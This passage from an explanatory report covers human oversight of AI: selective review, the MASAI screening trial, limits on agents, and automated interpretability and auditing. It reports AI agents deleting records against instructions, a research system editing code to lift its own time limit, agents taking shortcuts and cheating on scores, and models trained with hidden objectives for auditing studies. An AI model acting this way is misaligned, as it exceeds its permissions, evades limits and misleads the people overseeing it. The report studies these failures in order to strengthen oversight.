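The ICO's impact assessment quotes a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly. Only 2% reported no oversight. It also cites Bank of England figures showing that 55% of AI applications in financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. On these figures, human involvement appears close to universal.

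But they come from the organisations themselves and don't show what the checks achieve. The ICO's study of recruitment, which drew on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, gives reason for doubt. Many of the employers described their tools as decision support, but the regulator found that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. A tool that filters out applicants before anyone reads their CVs has made a decision about them, even if a manager later interviews the rest.

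The employers were not a random sample, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is across the economy. But it casts doubt on the ICO's own suggestion, in the impact assessment, that few businesses report automated decision-making because many of their systems retain some human involvement. Some of those businesses may have mislabelled their systems, in which case they would owe people safeguards that they don't provide.

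### Green's case against oversight policies

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries outside Europe with similar but less specific requirements. Green, whose work the paper cites, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials may disregard the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful.

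In his view, all three approaches assume that people can provide effective oversight, which the evidence does not support. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a nominal reviewer. Discretion doesn't help much if officials can't tell when to use it. Requiring meaningful input is better in principle, but the usual ways to achieve it, such as explanations and training, have a poor record.

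Green's more serious criticism is that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security, and the official may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the planned human oversight works. Second, the public or its representatives would review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. If the evidence showed that officials could not correct the system's errors, the agency could not cite their presence to justify using the system.

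The proposal fits public agencies better than a private lender, which has no electorate, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from the lender. One objection is that existing officials never had to prove their accuracy, so a strict test could keep a flawed human procedure even when an automated one would be somewhat better. The agency could answer this by comparing the two procedures in its justification. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't go as far as Green. They require that overseers have certain abilities and support, but they don't expressly require anyone to show by experiment that the overseers reduce harm.

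### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways an inspector could find out whether the lender's oversight is effective. In one, an auditor with a checklist might ask whether the officer has been told about automation bias, has received adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but the lender could pass every item while its officers miss most errors. The list could also grow without limit, since the officer's skills, the length of a shift and many other conditions affect how effective oversight is.

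Some organisations may not attempt even a checklist. A contributor to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that when teams are asked to document their oversight, they point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the competence, training or support that Article 26 requires.

The other method is to test the overseers. Researchers could watch them work with the system for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden. They could also compare several designs, for example different kinds of explanation. Langer and colleagues think only this method, of the two, provides evidence of effectiveness, but they warn that it takes expertise and money, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another.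 It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff.

A rough calculation suggests that such a test may need more than 500 files, and even 500 are a lot of work for a small lender. Suppose the lender's model is wrong in 5% of cases. Review then reduces errors only if the share of errors caught is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions overturned. The lender gives its officers 500 files, 100 of them with planted errors. They catch 60 of the errors and overturn 12 of the 400 correct decisions. The ratio is 60% to 3%, or 20, which is just above the threshold. But with so few files, the true share of correct decisions overturned could easily be anywhere from about 1.3% to 4.7%. At 4.7% the ratio would be below 13, and the officers would add more errors than they removed.

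Some legal aims are hard to test at any scale. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so experts may disagree about whether an officer was right to override a refusal. Langer and colleagues fear that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify afterwards whatever it had done. Small businesses without a legal department might instead avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

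Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. For credit models, the provider may be better placed to run the experiment than each lender, because it can recruit officers from many customers and test the same screen on all of them. A lender would then need to check only whether its own officers work under similar conditions, since results from officers who had ten minutes per file would be weak evidence about officers who have ninety seconds.

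## Reviewing fewer cases, or setting limits in advance

Checking every AI output is often too expensive. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and an officer needs two minutes for each, the checks take about 333 hours, which is a full working day for 42 people. In practice the lender would need more, because nobody checks files attentively for eight hours without a break. At $30 an hour, the work costs $10,000 a day. If officers check only the 5% of applications about which the model is least certain, the lender needs about two people and spends about $500 a day.

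In selective review, people check only some of the cases, chosen at random or because they are uncertain or high-stakes. This suits separate decisions, such as approving loans or reading scans. AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions, usually need limits set in advance as well.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

Most models that sort cases into categories give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these serves as a measure of confidence. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, states when a machine should abstain and leave the case to somebody else. In its simplest form, the machine abstains when

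1 − p > r / c

where p is the probability of the model's preferred answer, r is the cost of handing the case over and c is the cost of an error. The left side is the chance that the model is wrong. If two minutes of an officer's time cost $1 and an error costs $200, then r/c is 0.005, and the lender should send her every application on which the model is less than 99.5% confident.

This assumes that the officer is always right. Suppose instead that she corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of correct ones, and that a wrongful override also costs $200. Sending her a case with a chance q of being wrong is then worthwhile if

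200 × (0.6q − 0.05(1 − q)) > 1

which is true when q is above about 8.5%. The lender should therefore send her only the cases on which the model is less than 91.5% confident. An error-prone reviewer should see far fewer files than Chow's rule suggests at first sight.

Officers are also better at some files than at others. Learning to defer is a method that takes this into account by training the model together with a second component that decides who handles each case. Training minimises

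Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × mᵢ + sᵢ × (hᵢ + r)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if case i goes to the officer and 0 if the model decides it, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the costs of the errors that the model and the officer would make on it. Take two applicants on whom the model is 70% confident, so its expected error cost is 0.3 × $200 = $60 for each. One is a seasonal worker, a group the officer judges correctly 90% of the time. The officer's expected cost is $20 plus $1 for her time, so the case should go to her. The other applicant has foreign income, which the officer judges correctly only 60% of the time. Her expected cost is $80 plus $1, so the model should keep the case.

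Because the sum counts the model's errors only on the cases it keeps, training can concentrate on getting those right. But the method needs many past decisions by the officer where the right answer is known. Lenders rarely know the right answer for applications they refused, and the data goes out of date when the officer leaves.

Neither method catches confident errors. If the model misreads a payslip, it may refuse the applicant with 99% confidence, and no officer will see the file. The same happens to the fruit picker if the model treats low January deposits as a sure sign of financial trouble.

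Even so, selective review can do better than reviewing everything. Suppose the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 150 of them are among the 500 cases it is least certain about. The table compares three policies, with the same officer as before.

| Policy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review of the least certain 5% | 90 | about 18 | about 428 |
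| Review of everything | 300 | 475 | 675 |

Selective review does better because the officer sees few correct decisions that she could wrongly change. But she never had a chance to notice 350 of the remaining errors. Under the GDPR, an EU lender would also have to treat the 9,500 cases she doesn't review as solely automated decisions and provide the required safeguards.

### Drawing cases at random

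Confident errors appear in a random sample about as often as they occur among all decisions. If 1% of the model's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 299 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Reviewing those cases at two minutes each takes about ten hours. The required sample is about the same size whether the lender decides 10,000 cases a day or a million, but it is much larger for rarer errors. If only 0.1% of decisions are wrong, the lender needs 2,995 cases for the same chance.

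The calculation holds only if the officer recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, she needs 498 cases for the same chance of finding one. It would therefore make sense for her to assess the sampled files thoroughly and without seeing the model's answer, to prevent automation bias. At ten minutes per file, 299 files take about 50 hours, which a lender could spread over a month.

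A general sample can miss a problem in a small group. If seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants, a sample of 299 contains about six of them, too few to show much. The lender can draw a separate sample from that group. If the model is wrong on 5% of seasonal workers' applications, reviewing 59 of them gives the lender a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Sampling protects the system's accuracy but does little for most people who receive wrong decisions. At an error rate of 1%, the model makes 100 wrong decisions in a day of 10,000, and a sample of 299 contains about three of them, which the officer can correct. The other 97 applicants benefit only if the sample reveals a pattern and the lender goes back over old decisions. Sampling therefore belongs to systemic oversight in the layered scheme of Gaube and colleagues. Systemic oversight aims to prevent future harm, so an applicant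 refused today still needs a working appeal.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides the best evidence that an organisation can safely concentrate human attention on riskier cases. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

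*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks only at the end of their own reading.

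If a tenth of examinations need two readers and the rest need one, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The reduction in the trial was 44.2%. The table combines the trial's results with later figures on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI triage | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
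| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI triage found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. The additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and detections of the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer did not increase. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra cancers were clinically relevant.

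Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the radiologists overlooked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI triage and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show a reduction. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

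Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI triage, at 80.5% (338 of 420) compared with 73.8% (262 of 355). Sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, so some of the improvement could come from finding harmless cancers.

MASAI supports reducing human review of low-risk cases, but not removing it entirely, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

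The trial's software also illustrates the problem of confident errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined how the same version had scored earlier mammograms. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had only one reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, and a second reader would not have found those.

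Some screening systems work without a specialist at the point of care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial of one that looks for diabetic eye disease. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A specialist who examines the patients it flags will find most of the false alarms. Nobody examines the patients it clears, so checking an occasional random sample of them for missed cases would be especially valuable.

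### Why people can't approve every action of an agent

An AI agent takes a goal in plain language, divides it into steps and carries them out with software tools, for instance by editing files, running code or sending messages. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 720 an hour. If each action takes two minutes to check, 24 people would have to work continuously to keep up with a single agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve each action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions.

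Many AI agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking to let the agent continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also have a reason to approve the steps, because they want to get their work done.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, though. If one action in 200 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user still approves 99.5% of actions, almost as many as a user who approves everything. A developer who publishes approval rates would also need to show how users respond to harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether people take longer over more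 complex actions. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

Careless approvals may also affect later cases, because developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make later oversight even worse. They describe this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it.

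Checking the record afterwards takes a lot of work too. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that effective oversight needs knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. In the systems they saw, developers had concentrated on intervention and neglected the knowledge and observation people need to tell when to intervene.

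### Limits that the agent cannot change

People can do much of the work of overseeing an agent before it starts. Passi and Singh call this steering and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration means setting boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open, which services it can use and how much computing time it gets. Guidance means telling the agent how to do the task within those boundaries.

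Written instructions alone are a weak limit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an entrepreneur who used a coding agent to build software on top of a database of contacts. He had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. If the agent had lacked permission to delete records, it could not have deleted them, whether or not it followed his instructions.

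A technical limit can also fail if the agent can change it. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, it limited how long each experiment could run. Some experiments took too long, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit needs to be somewhere the agent can't access.

Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect missing documents and prepare loan files. The lender could let the agent read applications but not alter them, let it message only applicants, and cap the number of messages it sends per day. Whoever sets these limits doesn't need to follow the agent's reasoning, but does need to know everything its tools can do. If the agent can also run code, it may find a way to send messages that the cap doesn't cover. Whoever sets the limits must also foresee which actions could do harm, which is difficult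 with a flexible system.

Deciding how much guidance to give an agent is similarly difficult. With too little, the agent may choose an unsuitable method, but users who specify everything have done much of the work themselves. In one small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt made it more expensive to run.

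Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to aviation. They propose that the authority an organisation gives an agent should match the technical containment, testing and human oversight in place. A mismatch creates risk if the agent has too much authority and needless friction if it has too little. The proposal is sensible, but they present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

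### Undoing actions and reviewing plans

If people can reverse an action, they can review it after it happens. A coding agent can work on a copy of the software, and the lender's agent can save letters as drafts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes at once, because related actions are easier to judge together.

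Users have to know which effects they can undo. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is easy. A lender can withdraw a wrongful refusal, but the applicant may already have lost the apartment. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Passi and Singh describe an analysis of how fruit flies walk, in which an agent may pass data between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. If the agent ignores the difference, every label moves by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so nobody has a reason to undo the agent's work.

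People can also make fewer checks by approving a plan instead of each step. The reviewer then needs to know how to do the task properly and whether the agent kept to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A laboratory case shows why this is risky. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted margin. A reviewer who checked only the expected plan and the final figures would have approved both. The researchers found the shortcut when they examined how the agent had produced the result.

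A reviewer needs a faithful record of what the agent did. Passi and Singh consider an agent's own explanation of why it acted a poor substitute, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. A reviewer can do this for a few randomly chosen runs, even if there are too many logs to read them all.

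People can also look for a few signs of a serious fault. One of the researchers checked the fly analysis by graphing the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong at an earlier stage. The check takes seconds, but it depends on knowing how flies walk, and it would not reveal labels that are off by one frame.

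### When an agent should stop and ask

Escalation means the agent pauses and refers a decision to a person. The Singapore Consensus recommends deciding when to escalate according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If the agent asks only when it is uncertain, escalation has the same weakness as Chow's rule, because an agent that is confidently wrong will proceed without asking. Fixed triggers are safer because they apply however confident the agent is. The lender could require approval for any payment above $5,000 or any message to someone other than the applicant.

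The person who answers needs to understand what the agent has done so far, what it proposes and what would happen if she refused. She may have been working on something else for hours, so a bare request to approve "step 46" is of little use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the agent could offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. If one agent passes work to others, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain.

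It also recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This saves effort, but the evidence has to be strong enough for the work the agent will do without approval. After 299 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, a lender can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of similar tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent could still fail almost ten times daily. A clean record with $50 payments is also weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with payments of $50,000.

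### Choosing an arrangement

The stakes determine how much a check is worth, as in Chow's rule, but they don't show that it will work. If a decision can be reversed, the check can wait until after it is made. The speed and number of decisions determine whether a person could act in time and look at every case. How easily a reviewer can see an error matters just as much, because a reviewer who can't recognise errors adds only expense or new errors.

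| Decision | Features that matter most | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a small loan | High volume, often reversible | Review of uncertain cases, a random sample and an appeal |
| Reading a mammogram | High stakes, and a missed cancer may stay hidden for months | One reader for every image and a second for high-risk scores |
| Reorganising files in a copy of a database | Fast and easy to undo | Limits set in advance and review of the finished batch |
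| Paying out a large loan | Hard to reverse, but rare enough to check | Approval of each payment by someone who can verify the details |
| Emergency braking in a car | Too fast for anyone to intervene | Limits set in advance, testing and review of the records |

An organisation can sometimes change these features. If the lender holds every payment for a day, an officer can stop a payment that would otherwise be fast and irreversible. If it shows the relevant line of the payslip next to the figure the model used, one kind of error becomes easy to see.

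The hardest decisions are high-stakes and irreversible, happen too fast for a person to review, and go wrong in ways a reviewer would not notice. Requiring a person to sign off on them would slow the system down without making it much safer. If the organisation can't change any of these features, and testing can't show that serious errors are rare enough, it should not give the decision to the system.

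## Using AI to interpret and review AI

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, contains 307,200 neurons, small units that each compute one number from their inputs. A researcher who spent ten minutes working out what each neuron responds to would need about 51,000 hours, or 25 working years, and current models are far larger. The logs of AI agents are also too long for people to read in full. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI for both kinds of work. Automated interpretability uses AI systems to describe and test the inner workings of other AI systems. An AI judge is a model that grades outputs in place of a human rater.

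### Describing a neuron and testing the description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied automated interpretability to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given word, and a high number means a strong response. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method's three steps.

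1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation for each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 sees only this description and a text, and predicts the activation for each word.
3. A program calculates the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. This is the description's score.

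Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters and wants to know what one of the model's neurons does. The table compares two possible descriptions of the neuron on a six-word passage.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "falling behind on debts" | Predicted from "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| missed | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| payments | 8 | 8 | 8 |
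| last | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| winter | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones and bars for averages, the score is

Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

For "falling behind on debts" this is 64 / √(62 × 85.3), or 0.88. For "money" it is 0.70, so the first description is better. But neither mentions that the neuron also responds to "winter", which the lender most needs to know if its model treats a seasonal worker's winter as financial trouble.

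In a stricter test, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation between the real and predicted activations.

The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those people wrote. Some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly, because they respond to several unrelated things or to something people have no word for.

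Later researchers have mostly described features instead of neurons. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature stands for a single concept. Scoring these descriptions has also become simpler. In "detection", a language model only has to judge whether a passage activates the feature, and in "fuzzing", whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it.

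The research group EleutherAI estimates that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise puts the saving at about 150-fold. At less than a tenth of a cent per feature, millions of descriptions are affordable to produce, but it is much harder to tell which are right.

### What a high score can hide

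*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases that their descriptions implied they would. The descriptions also covered only half of the phrases that the neurons responded to.

Such descriptions can score well because each was tested on only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

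Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If one neuron represents the year, setting it to the value it has for a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons affected answers in this way. A description can therefore predict when a neuron is active without accurately describing how the model reaches its answer.

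Even untrained models can get good interpretability scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger networks, the scores were similar to those for trained networks. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe.

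A scorer may not need to read the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The software had cut most of the activating passages so that the word with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle word was highlighted was 97.9% accurate, while language models that read the descriptions were 83.8% accurate. Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a different assumption about their positions, the rule was 88.0% accurate.

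The language models probably weren't using this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. When Chen removed the clue, one commercial scoring model achieved a correlation of 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using their content. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without reading the description. This takes little effort, and without it a reader can't tell whether 84% is a good result.

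### AI judges compared with people

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, consider human evaluation the gold standard and accept AI judges only to the extent that they agree with people. In their test, the judge sees five excerpts without any description of the feature that four of them activate, and has to pick out the fifth. The researchers took the test themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Largely the same features were easy or hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

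Machine-written descriptions can also be useful to experts. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used them to predict whether passages would activate certain features, and their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence of how useful an average description would be.

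Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. In *C2R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched the answers of human annotators 97.3% of the time, but the scores derived from those answers correlated at only 0.74. If 95 of 100 passages don't activate a feature, a judge that always says "no" agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

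In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether each of 40 descriptions was plausible, and they agreed on 92.5% of them. Their kappa of 0.83 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57%. The automated score matched one researcher on 38 descriptions and the other on 37, so it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

This comparison underlies a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. Researchers leave out one rater at a time and check that the judge agrees with the remaining raters as well as the omitted rater did, or falls short by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The sample has to be large enough to rule out a bigger shortfall, just as the MASAI trial had to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

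In a smaller comparison by Paulo and Belrose, the scores of two human raters correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's, so Claude could apparently replace one of them but not the other. Even that is uncertain, because the comparison covered only 40 features, with three to five questions on each.

AI judges can also have systematic biases despite good average agreement. They may favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or text written by a model like themselves. Asking twice with the order reversed can detect the first bias. Some weaknesses appear only in particular cases. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that an automated system did better overall than human users at explaining two neurons of an image model and predicting their activations, but 7 of the 16 users were better than the system at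 recognising trivial cases where the neuron did not respond.

### Agents that look for hidden flaws

A description of one feature doesn't show whether the whole model is safe, so researchers have built agents that choose their own experiments. MAIA, an early example that Atkinson and Feucht describe, could generate or edit an image, see how a neuron responded, and use the result to plan its next test.

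Researchers test whether such agents detect real problems by planting flaws for them to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how four teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective, without knowing what the objective was. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent attempted the same task and succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four runs would have been enough to reach that rate if they had failed independently and the system had always recognised a correct finding, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43%.

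*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secret geopolitical loyalties. The models usually didn't admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, a second AI model that wrote many different prompts for the model under investigation, raised this to 58.0%.

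Tools that look inside the model helped with some of the easier targets, but the best of them did worse overall than the second model, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own without helping the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes could not separate useful evidence from noise or draw the right conclusion. A stronger agent might do better, but planted flaws may differ from those that arise by accident.

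Some newer tools describe a model's activations in prose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, and report that these models matched or outperformed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped investigating agents in practice. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

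In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one model describe an activation in words and another try to reconstruct the activation from the description. No person has to write example descriptions. Their summary reports that agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on an auditing benchmark. The reconstruction step should discourage vague descriptions, but *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can still contain false claims and need independent confirmation before they are treated as audit findings.

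An audit method that succeeds on benchmarks may still miss problems in a real product. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can monitor this text for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring. This is another reason to check a model's own account against the log of its actions.

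### Automated researchers

AI agents can also try to repair the flaws. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten ways in which a model may misbehave, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests using the formula

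share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

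The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they may have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, but its check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

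For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

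Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas than the participants.

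The researchers see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. So people may not need to set the direction of research when success is easy to measure. But agents have no measure of success to work towards when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

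The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the code and later looked for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as best. However, the researcher and the reviewer were the same model, so the review could have missed any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise.

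### When checkers share a blind spot

Independence matters as much for AI checkers as for the two people who must confirm a biometric match. If two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

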